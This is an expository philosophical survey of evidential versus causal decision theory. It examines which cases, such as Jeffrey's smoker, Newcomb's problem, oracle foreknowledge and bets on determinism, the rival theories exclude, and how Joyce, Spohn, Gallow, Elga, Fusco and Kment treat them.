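| She has the good form | 99.01 | 94.05 | 0.5 |

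According to EDT, she should quit if she doesn't know which form of the gene she has, but continue once she knows, whichever form it is. The recommendation reverses because the probabilities of cancer given the gene stay fixed. As she becomes surer which form she has, the probabilities of cancer given each act converge, until both are 0.2 or both are 0.01.

Jeffrey gives more weight to the last column. However sure the smoker becomes about her gene, her probability of continuing stays between 0.5 and 0.9, so she can never be nearly certain of quitting or of continuing. He concludes that the gene has already committed her to one of two lotteries, with odds of 9 to 1 or 1 to 1 on smoking, and that she can choose neither the lottery nor its result. He agrees that continuing would be better for her, but he considers this only a preference about how the lottery turns out. By deliberating, in his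 view, she can only discover how her mind "is already made up".

Jeffrey treats Newcomb's problem similarly. He models the player's act and the predictor's forecast as independent draws from one urn, which contains tickets for one box and tickets for both in an unknown proportion. If she starts by thinking every proportion equally likely, her probability that the forecast is "both" is 2/3 if she takes both boxes and 1/3 if she takes one. The gap between these probabilities shrinks as she becomes surer what is in the urn. He gives a proportion x of "both" tickets a weight of xᵗ, where t grows with time, which makes the gap 1/(t + 3). Once t passes 997, the gap falls below 0.001 and taking both boxes looks better.

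The correlation fades here, as it does in Huttegger's model of the tickle defence, but Jeffrey thinks the player has been learning about an urn rather than reasoning her way to taking both boxes. He compares Newcomb problems to M. C. Escher's picture of a staircase that climbs back to its starting point, in which every step looks fine but the whole staircase is impossible.

### Joyce's reply

James Joyce replied in 2007 that Jeffrey had overlooked how closely an agent's beliefs about her present acts are tied to the causes of those acts, most importantly her own decision. By deciding, she creates new evidence about what she will do, which can outweigh any correlation she already knew of. The reply relies on a principle Joyce calls the evidential autonomy thesis, which Liu and Price (2019) quote in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*. According to this thesis, a rational agent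 may ignore any evidence she has about what she is likely to do while she deliberates. Joyce limits the thesis to acts that the agent is deliberating about now and thinks depend only on her decision.

Nine in ten people with the bad form of the gene smoke, but that is a statistic about people whose decisions we don't know. If the smoker firmly decides to quit, and her decisions are effective, she should be nearly sure that she will quit whichever form she has. If she becomes 99% sure that she will quit, and keeps her views about what smoking and quitting indicate about her gene, her probability of smoking given the bad form drops from 0.9 to about 0.05.

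Joyce's reply refutes Jeffrey's premise that the correlations in the story still control the probability of the act while the agent deliberates. It doesn't refute Jeffrey's test for a genuine decision, but the smoker can now pass that test. Her probabilities of cancer given continuing and given quitting can stay at 0.093 and 0.025 while her probability of continuing falls from 0.62 to 0.01. EDT still values quitting at about 1.8 more than continuing, so it recommends quitting, which most people think is bad advice if quitting does nothing for her health. The example is therefore an objection to EDT again.

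Jeffrey's description fits some smokers. He mentions people who have "quit" many times. If a smoker who firmly decides to quit is still 90% likely to smoke, then quitting is not one of her options, although trying to quit may be. Joyce's thesis does not apply to her either, since what she does depends on more than her decision. But hardly anyone has this trouble taking boxes, and Jeffrey himself says that the player can surely reach out and take whichever she likes.

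He also applies his argument to a prisoner's dilemma between Alma and Boris, who think alike, and concludes that Alma's problem is ignorance of what is moving her, not indecision. This is hard to believe, because Alma has to say something when she is asked to confess, and she can think about what to say even if she expects Boris to think in much the same way.

### Can an agent predict her own choice?

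Jeffrey and Joyce allow a deliberating agent to have probabilities for her own acts, but Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn deny that she can. Spohn wrote in 1977 that probably anyone would find such probabilities absurd, and Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. If they are right, the version of the Cartesian condition that forbids self-prediction excludes no decisions.

The ban may also support act-state independence. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, represents a decision problem as a causal graph, with a separate probability distribution over the states for each act. An arrow from a gene to smoking would require a probability of smoking given the gene, so the ban rules it out. Acts then have no causes in the graph, so an act and a state cannot have a common cause there. Spohn also requires the probabilities to fit the graph, so that things are correlated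 only if one influences the other or they have a common cause. Any state that the act does not influence must therefore have the same probability whichever act the agent supposes she will perform.

That would be an excellent defence of the Cartesian condition, since it would derive the condition from what it is to decide. But it depends on both the ban and the requirement that the probabilities fit the graph. Liu and Price point out that Frank Ramsey thought someone deliberating about p could have a degree of belief in q given p without having one in p. A player could accept the ban and still think the million more likely on the supposition that she takes one box. EDT would then still recommend taking one box, and CDT would still recommend taking both.

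### Betting on one's own acts

Herrmann reviews several arguments for the ban itself. Levi's assumes that a person's probabilities are the odds at which she would bet. Suppose we ask a commuter to name a number x between 0 and 1, and pay her 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it does not. She does best on average by naming her real probability of rain. Now suppose the payment depends in the same way on whether she takes her umbrella. If she names 0.7 and takes it, she gets 91 cents. She can get the whole dollar by naming 1 and taking it, or by naming 0 and leaving it at home. If she would rather take it, she will name 1. So if betting reveals her probabilities, she was already certain that she would take the umbrella.

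Spohn's version uses ordinary bets. If staying at home is worth $5 more to someone than going to a party, she will accept any bet on her going that would win her more than $5 and refuse any that would win her less, whether she has to put up $1 or $1,000. We could infer her probability of rain from the odds at which she stops accepting bets on it, but there are no such odds for bets on her going. Liu and Price find the same thing in Ramsey's theory, where a bet on "I accept this gamble" only adds a prize for accepting it.

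Rabinowicz (2002) and Alan Hájek (2016) reply that the bet changes what it is supposed to measure. The commuter may have been 70% sure of taking her umbrella until someone offered her the bet. Similarly, a small glass of water has a temperature before a cold thermometer cools it. Joyce adds that Levi's bet reveals what the commuter believes after she has decided, whereas the question was what she believes while deciding.

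Rabinowicz also shows that the argument rules out too much. A large enough prize for going to a party next month would make an agent more likely to go, so bets cannot measure her probability for that act either, yet defenders of the ban usually let people predict their future choices. These replies seem decisive to me unless one defines a probability as a disposition to bet, and in that case the ban follows from the definition and tells us little about deciding.

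### What act probabilities are for

Spohn also argued that act probabilities have no use, because an agent chooses the act she likes most, however likely she thought it was. Jeffrey's formula for the value of an act divides by the act's probability, but the probability cancels out. Rabinowicz answers that act probabilities can exist even if they are useless. He also suggests a modest use for them, which is that an agent can spend less time thinking about options she is unlikely to take.

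Joyce thinks an agent must assign probabilities to her own acts to see herself as in control. On his view, she must be sure that if she decides on A, she will do A. If she also has a probability for deciding on A, she has one for doing it. Liu and Price object that her certainty that she will carry out her decision is conditional, so she can have it without any view of how likely she is to decide on A. They are right, so Joyce's case depends on his further view that forming an intention partly consists in coming to believe that one will act.

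The Psychopath Button provides a better answer to Spohn. CDT favours pressing only while Paul's probability of pressing is below 1/22, and his other probabilities can commit him to a figure for pressing. Suppose he is 95% confident that he is a psychopath conditional on pressing, 5% conditional on refraining, and 14% overall. His probability of pressing must then be 0.1. A defender of the ban has to say that Paul lacks at least one of these three figures while he deliberates, but CDT needs the 14% and the ratifiability test needs the other two.

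This cannot happen under act-state independence, because the probability of each state then doesn't depend on how likely the agent thinks each act is. Act probabilities are therefore useless to CDT in those cases. But it would be circular to infer from this that agents never have act probabilities, and then to use that conclusion to defend act-state independence.

### When the agent already knows what she will do

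Herrmann thinks that Levi's best argument is about the purpose of rules of choice. Such a rule should divide the options open to an agent into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Suppose she is certain that she will choose rationally and knows which option is best. She must then give every other option a probability of zero. But Levi says an option is not open to her if she is certain she will not take it. Only the best option is then open, so there are no unacceptable options for the rule to exclude. Frederic Schick showed in 1979 that she need not believe she is rational. She only needs to know which rule she follows and which option it selects.

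Joyce and Hájek argue that an act can still be open to an agent who is certain she won't perform it. Hájek says that someone who is certain he will choose the red wine is still able to choose the white. According to Joyce, the agent has this ability because her certainty rests on her own decision. If she changed her mind, she would destroy her old evidence and create new evidence that she will perform the other act.

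Herrmann objects that the agent is also certain she will not change her mind. She therefore expects the ability that Joyce and Hájek give her never to affect what happens. This violates his austerity requirement that a model contain only what the agent thinks might be the case. People who believe in free will may not mind, but it is a real drawback for anyone who wants to model an agent as part of nature.

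One can reject the ban without settling this. Levi's argument works only at the end of deliberation, when the agent has taken everything into account. Before then, she can be certain that she will choose the best option without knowing which option that is. Each option can then have a positive probability, and a rule of choice can still forbid some of them. So the argument shows only that deliberation is over once she knows what she will do, and those who reject the ban can accept that.

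### Is the dispute about words?

Liu and Price think that much of the disagreement over whether an agent can have beliefs about what she will choose while she is deliberating is terminological. Ramsey distinguished between finding out whether something is true and making it true, and he counted an agent's present act as making something true. When she leans towards A, he would say that she is forming an intention, and that a belief about what she will do comes afterwards. Joyce would say that her belief that she will decide on A is growing stronger, and that such beliefs are self-fulfilling. Both deny that she has to work out what she will do from her past behaviour.

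They explain this agreement with an idea from the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe that it is raining, you think about the weather, not about yourself. If someone asks what you are about to do, you normally think about what would be best to do. You could instead predict your choice as an outsider would, but then you would have stopped deliberating. Liu and Price imagine a man whose phone assistant, Siri, predicts his choices from his purchases and restaurant bookings. Siri assigns probabilities to his acts while he deliberates. Whether he does too depends on whether we count Siri as part of him.

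This explains well why "I will probably take my umbrella" is no reason to take it. But it does not show that Newcomb's problem is not a decision, because a person can ignore evidence about which act he will perform without ignoring what that act would be evidence of. If Siri fills the boxes, for example, the man may ignore his past purchases when he decides, and still think that if he takes one box, Siri has probably predicted it.

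### Control without a moment of choice

Herrmann looks for a position between Levi's and Joyce's. On his account, an agent takes something to be under her control when she expects it to become more likely if she learns something that makes it more desirable.

Suppose the commuter is about to hear the weather forecast. She thinks there is a 70% chance that it will predict rain, in which case she will want her umbrella and take it, and a 30% chance that it will predict dry weather, in which case she will leave it at home. Her probability of taking the umbrella is therefore 0.7, which only reflects her uncertainty about the forecast. She does not think she controls the rain, because learning that her garden is parched would make rain more desirable to her but no more likely. On this view, act probabilities are compatible with control, and are how we recognise it. Control can also be partial,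 as when someone decides to run a marathon but knows that she may lose her nerve.

Herrmann concedes Levi's point that at the end of deliberation, when the agent has nothing more to learn, the best act has a probability of 1, and there is no moment when she has both several live options and full information about all of them. He thinks deliberation is enough without such a moment.

His account has an awkward result for ties, which he accepts. If two options are equally good and nothing the agent might learn would favour either, there is no difference in desirability for their probabilities to follow. The man in Damascus, once he is in equilibrium between the two cities, would not control which one he goes to, even though he can plainly walk to either.

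For most other cases, the test is a sensible way to tell whether an excluded problem is a decision. Jeffrey's smoker fails it, because learning that she has the good form of the gene would raise the desirability of continuing to smoke from 90.82 to 99.01 but lower its probability from 0.62 to 0.5. The player in Newcomb's problem normally passes. If a two-boxer learned that the $1,000 was counterfeit and that she would be fined for holding it, she would become less likely to take both boxes, and a good predictor would have foreseen that. A theorist who adopts Herrmann's test can therefore exclude the smoker, as Jeffrey describes her, on the ground that she has no decision to make, but needs a different reason to exclude Newcomb's problem.

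### Spohn's reflexive graphs

Spohn favored taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem for about thirty years, then changed his mind without giving up CDT. In his 2012 paper, he adds to his graphs a node for the decision itself, meaning the whole state of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. He calls these graphs reflexive because in them the agent thinks about the causes of her own act.

He introduces them with Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, and since you know this now, it seems you cannot form the intention.

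In the ordinary graph, drinking doesn't affect the scan, so CDT advises against it. In the reflexive graph, arrows run from the decision to both the scan and the drinking. Deciding to drink brings $10,000 in exchange for a few hours' illness, so CDT recommends it. This works only if being decided rules out reconsidering in the morning, which Spohn builds into his definition of being decided.

Spohn draws Newcomb's problem in the same way, with arrows from the player's decision to the prediction and to her act. If the predictor is right 90% of the time about either decision, CDT values each decision as EDT values the corresponding act, so it recommends deciding on one box. Removing the decision node leaves an arrow from the act to the prediction. Spohn explains that this arrow represents their common cause, the omitted decision, rather than backward causation. The act is now correlated with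 a state that it does not influence, so he has given up the act-state independence that his earlier graphs guaranteed. He also weakens the ban on self-prediction, so that the reflexive graph contains probabilities for the agent's acts, but she does not use the probability of her present act in choosing it.

The recommended choice depends on where the arrows go in the causal graph. In the graph behind the tickle defence, an unknown factor influences both the prediction and the decision, and CDT recommends taking both boxes. Spohn makes the same distinction for smoking. If the desire to smoke itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, instead of sharing a genetic cause with cancer, it would be better not to have the desire, and so not to smoke.

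An obvious objection is that the player in Newcomb's problem decides in front of the boxes, after the prediction has been made. Spohn answers that she may have been committed to one box all along, simply by being rational, much as people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered the question. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account, and it is certainly weaker than his treatment of the toxin puzzle, where the scientist explicitly asks for an early decision. If the player can still reconsider in front of the boxes, then under CDT taking both is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever she decided before. And someone who first hears of the problem when the boxes are on the table may have no earlier commitment to discover, but she still has to choose.

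## May foreknowledge and determinism be excluded?

Like Jeffrey, causal decision theorists have excluded cases, mostly ones in which their own theory gives an awkward answer. In some, the agent has information from the future, and in others she believes that the past and the laws of nature determine what she will do.

### Lewis and the oracle

In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow reserves the word "foreknowledge" for knowledge that future events cause. Most knowledge of the future, such as the knowledge that it will snow in Toronto next winter, is not of this kind. An agent might get foreknowledge from an oracle who sees the future as other people see what is in front of them. Perhaps there are no oracles, but such cases arise for anyone who thinks she may have met one.

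David Lewis set such agents aside in his 1981 paper, calling these cases "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". A case's difficulty is not an independent reason for excluding it, and Lewis's own version of CDT has an obvious difficulty here. On Gallow's reading, it values an act by the chances of its outcomes at the time of choice. Suppose someone is about to flip a fair coin, and the agent can pay $50 for a bet that returns $150 on heads. An oracle tells her that the coin will land tails. The chance of heads is still 0.5, so on this theory the bet is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = $25, and she should buy it although she knows she will lose.

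Lewis could hardly say that the agent's beliefs are too confused for decision theory, because his own theory of chance allows for people like her, as Price (2011) points out in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*. According to Lewis's Principal Principle, someone who knows the chance of an event should be exactly that confident that it will happen, unless she has "inadmissible" evidence, such as a look into a crystal ball. In that case, she should follow the inadmissible evidence instead. Lewis could therefore tell the agent to be nearly certain of tails. Once she has that belief, a preference for money and a bet to consider, it is hard to see what else a decision theory could need.

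In *No Crystal Balls* (2020), Jack Spencer tries to defend CDT by denying that certain kinds of foreknowledge are possible. He thinks that if the agent knows the coin will land tails, the chance of heads is no longer 0.5, so under CDT she should refuse the bet. But this helps only an agent who shares Spencer's view of chance. An agent who thinks the coin is fair but trusts the oracle still has to decide whether to bet.

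Gallow's solution is simpler and needs no exclusion. If you decline a bet on heads and the coin lands heads, people will say that you would have won, even though the chance was only 0.5. They hold the result fixed because your betting would not have influenced it. CDT can do the same by including the result of the toss among the hypotheses about what the agent cannot affect. Since the agent is certain of tails, CDT then values the bet at −$50.

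### The sticker

Gallow's sticker case is harder because the oracle's news is partly about the agent's own choice. There are two Christmas gifts, one for her and one for her sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. She has a decorative sticker to put on either gift, and it doesn't affect who opens which. An oracle tells her that the gift she puts the sticker on contains the toy.

Suppose the toy is worth 1 to her and the coal 0. If she puts the sticker on her own gift, she can be certain that her gift contains the toy. If she puts it on her sister's, she can be certain that her own gift contains the coal. EDT therefore values the first act at 1 and the second at 0. CDT holds the contents of the gifts fixed. If she thinks each gift is equally likely to contain the toy, both acts are worth 0.5, and CDT is indifferent between them.

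Many people feel that she should put the sticker on her own gift. Gallow thinks they are confusing control over what she has reason to believe with control over the gifts. Suppose instead that her sister has the sticker, values the toy at $100, and has to pay $90 to put the sticker on her own gift. A friend who could see inside the gifts would think the payment was a waste, whichever gift contained the toy.

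This is the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, with an oracle in place of the predictor, and one-boxers will find it no more convincing here. But a causal decision theorist who accepts the argument in Newcomb's problem has no reason to see the sticker case as a problem for the theory, and so no reason to exclude it.

### Amending the theory or the idea of causation

Christopher Hitchcock (2016) thinks that CDT gives the wrong answer about the sticker, and he changes the order of the calculation. Before the oracle speaks, each combination of toy and sticker has a probability of 1/4. A causal decision theorist first updates on the oracle's news, which leaves two combinations with a probability of 1/2 each: the toy and the sticker are both on the agent's side, or both on her sister's. The theorist then supposes that the agent puts the sticker on her own gift. This does not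 move the toy, so the probability that the agent gets it is still 1/2. Hitchcock makes the supposition first and updates second. Supposing that the sticker is on the agent's gift leaves a probability of 1/2 that the toy is inside, and updating on the news then raises this to 1. The order matters only if the agent has evidence about something that her choice influences, so Hitchcock still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

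Reuben Stern (2021) goes further and holds the foreknown facts fixed when he supposes an act. In his example, smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle tells someone who would enjoy smoking that her lungs will blacken. Stern thinks she should smoke, since her lungs will blacken whatever she does. Gallow replies that she does not know that her lungs will blacken whatever she does. If nothing else is likely to blacken them, they will blacken because she smokes, and not smoking would have saved her life.

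Suppose an agent must choose between $1 and $100, and an oracle says that she will be $100 richer in ten minutes. Stern's theory holds this fixed even when supposing that she takes the $1, so it values the two acts equally and permits her to take the $1. This is a good reason to reject his theory, at least as a general one.

Price changes the concept of causation instead of the decision rule. He thinks causation is defined partly by how beliefs about it guide the conditional probabilities EDT uses. If an act remains evidence of something good even for the person deciding whether to do it, he would say that causation works unusually in that case, not that the act is evidence of something it doesn't cause. He models this on Ned Hall's proposal about chance, in which crystal balls are a sign that the chances are unusual. Price concludes that EDT and CDT are "subjective and objective faces of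 the same practical coin". He recommends taking one box in the most supernatural versions of Newcomb's problem and both boxes in more realistic ones.

This view doesn't require excluding any case, but Price expects experts to suspect a verbal trick. In the sticker case, the view seems to imply that the agent can cause her gift to have contained a toy when it was wrapped. A causal decision theorist can accept Price's use of "cause" and still ask whether the contents would have been different if the agent had put the sticker elsewhere.

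### When the news depends on the choice

In other cases of foreknowledge, CDT's advice depends on what the agent expects to do. Suppose she must flip either a black coin, which lands heads with probability 2/3, or a white coin, which lands tails with probability 2/3. If she flips the black coin, she wins $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails. If she flips the white coin, she neither wins nor loses money. An oracle tells her that the coin she flips will land tails.

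If she flips the black coin, the news is about that coin and she loses $90. If she flips the white coin, the news says nothing about how the black one would have landed, and flipping it would have been worth 2/3 × 90 − 1/3 × 90 = $30. Let c be her probability of flipping the black coin. CDT values flipping it at

−90c + 30(1 − c) = 30 − 120c,

and the white coin at 0. So it favours black if c is below 1/4 and white if c is above 1/4. Neither option is ratifiable.

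The opposite happens to a pauper who is about to go into battle. He has a 10% chance of surviving without armour and a 90% chance with it, but the armour would cost his life savings. Keeping his savings is worth 1 and his life is worth 10. An oracle tells him that he will survive. If he buys the armour, he should think it probably saved his life. If he does not, he should think he never needed it. If his probability of buying is b, CDT values buying at 9 + b and not buying at 11 − 9b. It therefore favours buying when b is above 1/5 and not buying when b is below 1/5, so both options are ratifiable.

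Most people first think that the agent should flip the white coin, because the coin will land tails anyway, and that the pauper should save his money, because he will live anyway. EDT recommends the same choices. Gallow thinks this reasoning is fatalistic. The agent knows that her coin will land tails, but not that it would land tails whichever coin she flipped.

Gallow does consider it a defect of CDT that its advice can depend on what the agent expects to do. But the coin case has the structure of Death in Damascus and the armour case has that of Skyrms's Nice Demon, and neither of those problems involves an oracle. A theorist who accepts the ratifiability condition and counts only pure options already excludes the coin case and keeps the pauper case. She needs no further rule about foreknowledge, and a theorist with another answer to unstable problems can use it here too. Gallow's argument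 against excluding foreknowledge is convincing for this reason, although it leaves CDT with its old problems.

### Bets on the past

Determinism is harder to dismiss than oracles, because many people take it seriously. It is the view that the state of the world at one time and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens later. Arif Ahmed has used it to construct counterexamples to CDT. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* discusses a version in which the agent is certain of determinism. She can raise her arm or not, and what she wins depends on whether P is true, where P is the proposition that yesterday's state of the world and the laws together guarantee that she will not raise it.

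| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Do not raise it | $1 | −$10 |

The agent cannot influence the past or the laws, so CDT assigns P the same probability, p, for both acts. Raising her arm is worth 11p − 1 and not raising it is worth 11p − 10. CDT recommends raising it, by a margin of $9, whatever p is. But she is certain that P is true if and only if she does not raise her arm, so she knows she will lose $1 if she raises it and win $1 if she does not. Ahmed and Kment both think she should not raise it.

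A causal decision theorist could reply that this is just Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, and accept the loss. That would be consistent, but here the agent is betting against what she is doing, and no predictor has set out to reward irrational people.

### Elga's proof

Adam Elga's *Confession of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2022) turns examples like this into a proof. Suppose the agent is very confident in D, a deterministic theory of the laws of nature. Let H be the proposition that the past was in one of the states that, according to D, lead to her raising her hand. She faces two problems, which Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2023) sets out with positive payoffs k, m and t.

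| | Raise her hand | Keep it down |
|---|---|---|
| First problem | k if D is true | k if D is false |
| Second problem | m if H is true | m if H is true, plus t in any case |

The proof has four premises:

- In the first problem she should raise her hand, because she is confident of D.
- In the second problem she should keep it down, however small t is compared with m. This is the causal theorist's verdict on Newcomb's problem, with H as the full box.
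- When she supposes that she does an act, she gives no probability to combinations that cannot be true together, such as D, H and keeping her hand down.
- The probabilities that she uses on each supposition are the same in both problems.

These cannot all be true. By the second premise, H cannot be more probable supposing she raises her hand than supposing she keeps it down. If it were, the better chance of winning m would outweigh a small enough t. In the first problem, if she raises her hand, D can be true only if H is, so her probability of winning is at most that of H. If she keeps it down and H is true, D must be false, so her probability of winning is at least that of H. Keeping her hand down is therefore at least as good as raising it, which contradicts the first premise.

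A causal decision theorist who holds the past fixed has to suppose that the laws would not hold if she acted differently. She then has no reason to bet on D, however confident she is of it.

### Is a determined agent choosing?

Some causal decision theorists exclude the awkward cases. Fusco notes that Lewis appears to have denied, on epistemic grounds, that anyone could face a problem like Elga's second one. James Joyce (2016) argues that if D is true, the agent is not really facing a choice, because only one of her apparent options is compatible with the past and the laws, though she cannot tell which. He concludes that she should deliberate as if D were false, even if she is confident that it is true. Joyce had earlier rejected Jeffrey's similar claim that a smoker whose gene has already committed her to smoking has no decision to make.

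For an agent who is certain of determinism, Joyce's reason would apply to every decision, including whether to take an umbrella. Ignoring the possibility that D is true would leave her nothing to deliberate about. An agent who is less certain would have to base every decision on the remaining possibilities. This usually does no harm, because rain, for example, is about as likely whether or not determinism is true. But it can do great harm if the payoffs depend on whether determinism is true, as Kment shows with the following bets.

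| | Determinism is true | Determinism is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on determinism | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Bet against it | −$1,000,000 | $1 |

Suppose the agent is 99% confident of determinism, whichever bet she takes. Following Joyce, she would look only at the right-hand column and bet against determinism to gain a dollar. Her expected payoff would be about −$990,000, compared with $990,000 for betting on determinism. Kment also thinks a determined act may still be chosen, since the past might determine what someone does by making her really decide to do it.

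Timothy Williamson and Alexander Sandgren (2021) suggest a narrower exclusion, which is close to act-state independence. They consider requiring that the facts about what each act would achieve do not depend on which act the agent performs. One of Ahmed's bets on the laws fails this test. The agent must assert or deny a deterministic law, and gains 1 if she speaks truly. With the past held fixed, the law would be false if she acted differently, so the facts about what each act would achieve depend on which act she performs. Williamson and Sandgren conclude that she does not face a genuine decision, and offer an explanation of why she seems to.

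This restriction excludes too little. Kment describes an agent, again certain of determinism, who can bet on yesterday's toss of a coin with a 60% chance of tails. If she raises her arm, she wins $1 if either P is true or the coin landed heads. If she does not, she wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Everything relevant is in the past, so what each act would achieve does not depend on what she does, and the restriction does not exclude the case. CDT values raising her arm at 0.6p + 0.4 and not raising it at 0.6p, so it recommends raising it. But if she raises it, P is false and she wins only on heads, with probability 0.4. If she does not, P is true and she wins on tails, with probability 0.6. CDT therefore recommends the act with the lower chance of winning, which is the kind of advice the restriction was meant to avoid.

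### Laws as predictors

Fusco tries to answer Elga without excluding anything, by rejecting his fourth premise. She treats the laws as a predictor who uses the past to work out what the agent will do. In many problems with predictors, learning what the prizes are changes what the agent expects to do, and so what she thinks has been predicted. The agent can therefore start both of Elga's problems with the same beliefs but have different beliefs in each by the time she acts.

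In her example, a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if he predicted that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if he predicted that she would go. If she is 75% confident that he predicted she would stay, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. As she inclines towards staying, she becomes surer that the money is in Hoboken. Now suppose instead that the predictor has paid $20 into her bank account if he predicted that she would stay, and that $5 is waiting in Secaucus either way. CDT then recommends going, which gets her $5 more whatever he predicted. She starts with the same beliefs in both problems, but no single set of final beliefs has to support both choices.

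Skyrms's account of deliberation already gives these two verdicts. Fusco's own rule, which is in effect to choose a ratifiable act, is more permissive. It lets the woman choose Secaucus in the first problem too, because by the time she arrives she will be confident that the money is there.

The New Jersey example works, but Elga's first problem differs from it in an important way. If the woman acted against the prediction, the predictor would be wrong and she would find no money. If Elga's agent acted against what D predicts, D would be false, and she wins by keeping her hand down exactly when D is false. Suppose Elga's agent has become certain that she will raise her hand and nearly certain of H. Fusco accepts Elga's third premise, and also accepts that supposing an act does not change the probability of anything the agent cannot affect. So on the supposition that the agent keeps her hand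 down, H is still nearly certain, D is almost certainly false, and she almost certainly wins. The same reasoning applies whatever the probability of H, so raising her hand never looks better, however her beliefs change during deliberation.

To avoid this, Fusco would need to explain how the agent should imagine acting differently when the past and the laws rule that out. She prefers not to say which of the two would then have been different. She has some sympathy with Joyce, and thinks his analysis is right if determinism means that the agent cannot choose which option to believe she is bringing about.

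### Mixing the two theories

Kment keeps the determinist cases and changes CDT. He starts from the "unaffected facts", which are the facts that the agent's decision does not influence, including the laws and normally the whole past. In his view, she should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with these facts, because there is no point in imagining that they are different. If she is certain that they determine what she does, assuming that an act is compatible with them amounts to assuming that she does it, and Kment's theory agrees with EDT. If she is certain that they leave her act open, it agrees with CDT. Otherwise she takes a weighted average,

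w × (EDT's value if her act is determined) + (1 − w) × (CDT's value if it is not).

The weight w for an act is her probability that the unaffected facts determine what she does, given that they are compatible with that act.

This gives the right answer to Ahmed's bet on the past, since an agent who is certain of determinism should use EDT and leave her arm down. It also implies that an agent who is confident of determinism should bet on it. But the theory sometimes has odd results when an agent is less certain. Suppose she must assert or deny a deterministic law L, and wants to speak truly. She thinks there is a 60% chance that L is true and guarantees that she will deny it, a 10% chance that L is true and guarantees that she will assert it, and a 30% chance that L is false and leaves both acts open. To evaluate asserting L, she ignores the first possibility, which gives her a probability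 of 0.1/0.4, or 1/4, of speaking truly. To evaluate denying it, she ignores the second, which gives her a probability of 0.3/0.9, or 1/3. So she should deny a law that she is 70% sure of. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but others may not.

Kment also considers an objection about sudden changes in the value of acts. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is 99% accurate and there is an even chance that the opaque box is full. If the agent is certain that the past gives one of her acts a chance of 0.9999, but does not guarantee it, taking one box is worth $500,000 to her and taking both is worth $501,000. If she is certain that the past guarantees her act, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. Kment answers that the relevant conditional probabilities change just as suddenly. That explains where the jump comes from, but not why the last 0.0001 should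 matter so much to someone choosing between these acts.

Kment's theory excludes very little, but it gives up much of what causal decision theorists wanted to keep. Suppose the figures in this version of Newcomb's problem are the same whether or not determinism is true, and the agent at first thinks each choice equally likely. Taking one box is better by $979,000 if the past determines her act and worse by $1,000 if it does not, so she should take one box whenever w is above about 0.001. This corresponds to a probability of only about 0.2% that her act is determined, and few people can be sure enough that determinism is false to go below that.

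## How much of everyday decision-making is excluded?

A theory loses little by excluding oracles and bets on the laws of nature, because few people encounter them. Choices that depend on what other people expect of us are much more common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls realistic versions of Newcomb's problem plentiful. In the abstract of the talk *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, however, the philosopher R. A. Briggs argues that real cases in which the decision rules disagree are rare. Both claims could be true, because a condition can fail without changing what the agent should do.

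### Two ways to count

Suppose an agent gets a large prize L only if the world is in a good state, and a small prize s, whatever the state, if she chooses the greedy act instead of the modest one. Newcomb's problem has this shape. Let

g = P(good state | modest act) − P(good state | greedy act).

EDT values the modest act at L × P(good state | modest act) and the greedy act at L × P(good state | greedy act) + s, so it recommends the modest act when g is greater than s/L. If the agent cannot affect the state, CDT recommends the greedy act whatever g is. Act-state independence fails whenever g is not zero, but EDT and CDT disagree only when g is greater than s/L.

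This threshold is 0.001 in Newcomb's problem and 0.1 in a prisoner's dilemma that Jeffrey considers in *Decision*, with utilities of 0, 1, 10 and 11. If the other prisoner is equally likely to match either act, EDT recommends silence only if the probability of a match is more than 55%.

An ordinary case might involve a lender who is slightly better than chance at judging character. He has interviewed an applicant for a loan that is worth $1,000 to her, and has decided whether to approve it but not told her. He approved it if and only if he expected her to be honest on an expenses form that nobody will check, and he judges 60% of applicants correctly, whether or not they are honest. Suppose she cares only about money. If she can add $50 to her expenses by cheating, EDT assigns honesty an expected value of 0.6 × 1,000 = $600 and cheating 0.4 × 1,000 + 50 = $450, so EDT recommends honesty while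 CDT recommends cheating. If she can add $300, EDT values cheating at $700, and both theories recommend it. Her act is equally good evidence about the loan in both versions, but this evidence changes EDT's recommendation only in the first.

How many everyday decisions are excluded also depends on which condition the theorist adopts. If the lender announces his decision before the applicant fills in the form, she already knows whether she has the loan. Act-state independence then holds, and EDT and CDT both recommend cheating. But the lender still responded to what she was disposed to do, so the *acts only* condition fails.

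### Similar people

Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) and David Lewis (1979) pointed out that a prisoner's dilemma between people who think alike is a Newcomb problem for each of them. According to Wolfgang Schwarz's review, *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, these dilemmas are the only realistic Newcomb problems Arif Ahmed accepts in chapter 4 of *Evidence, Decision, and Causality* (2014).

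How alike the prisoners must be for EDT and CDT to disagree depends on the prison sentences. In *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a prisoner who confesses gets five years if his partner also confesses and none if she stays silent. If he stays silent, he gets eight years if she confesses and one if she doesn't. EDT recommends silence only if the chance that she does whatever he does is above 2/3, so if he puts that chance at 60%, EDT and CDT both recommend confessing.

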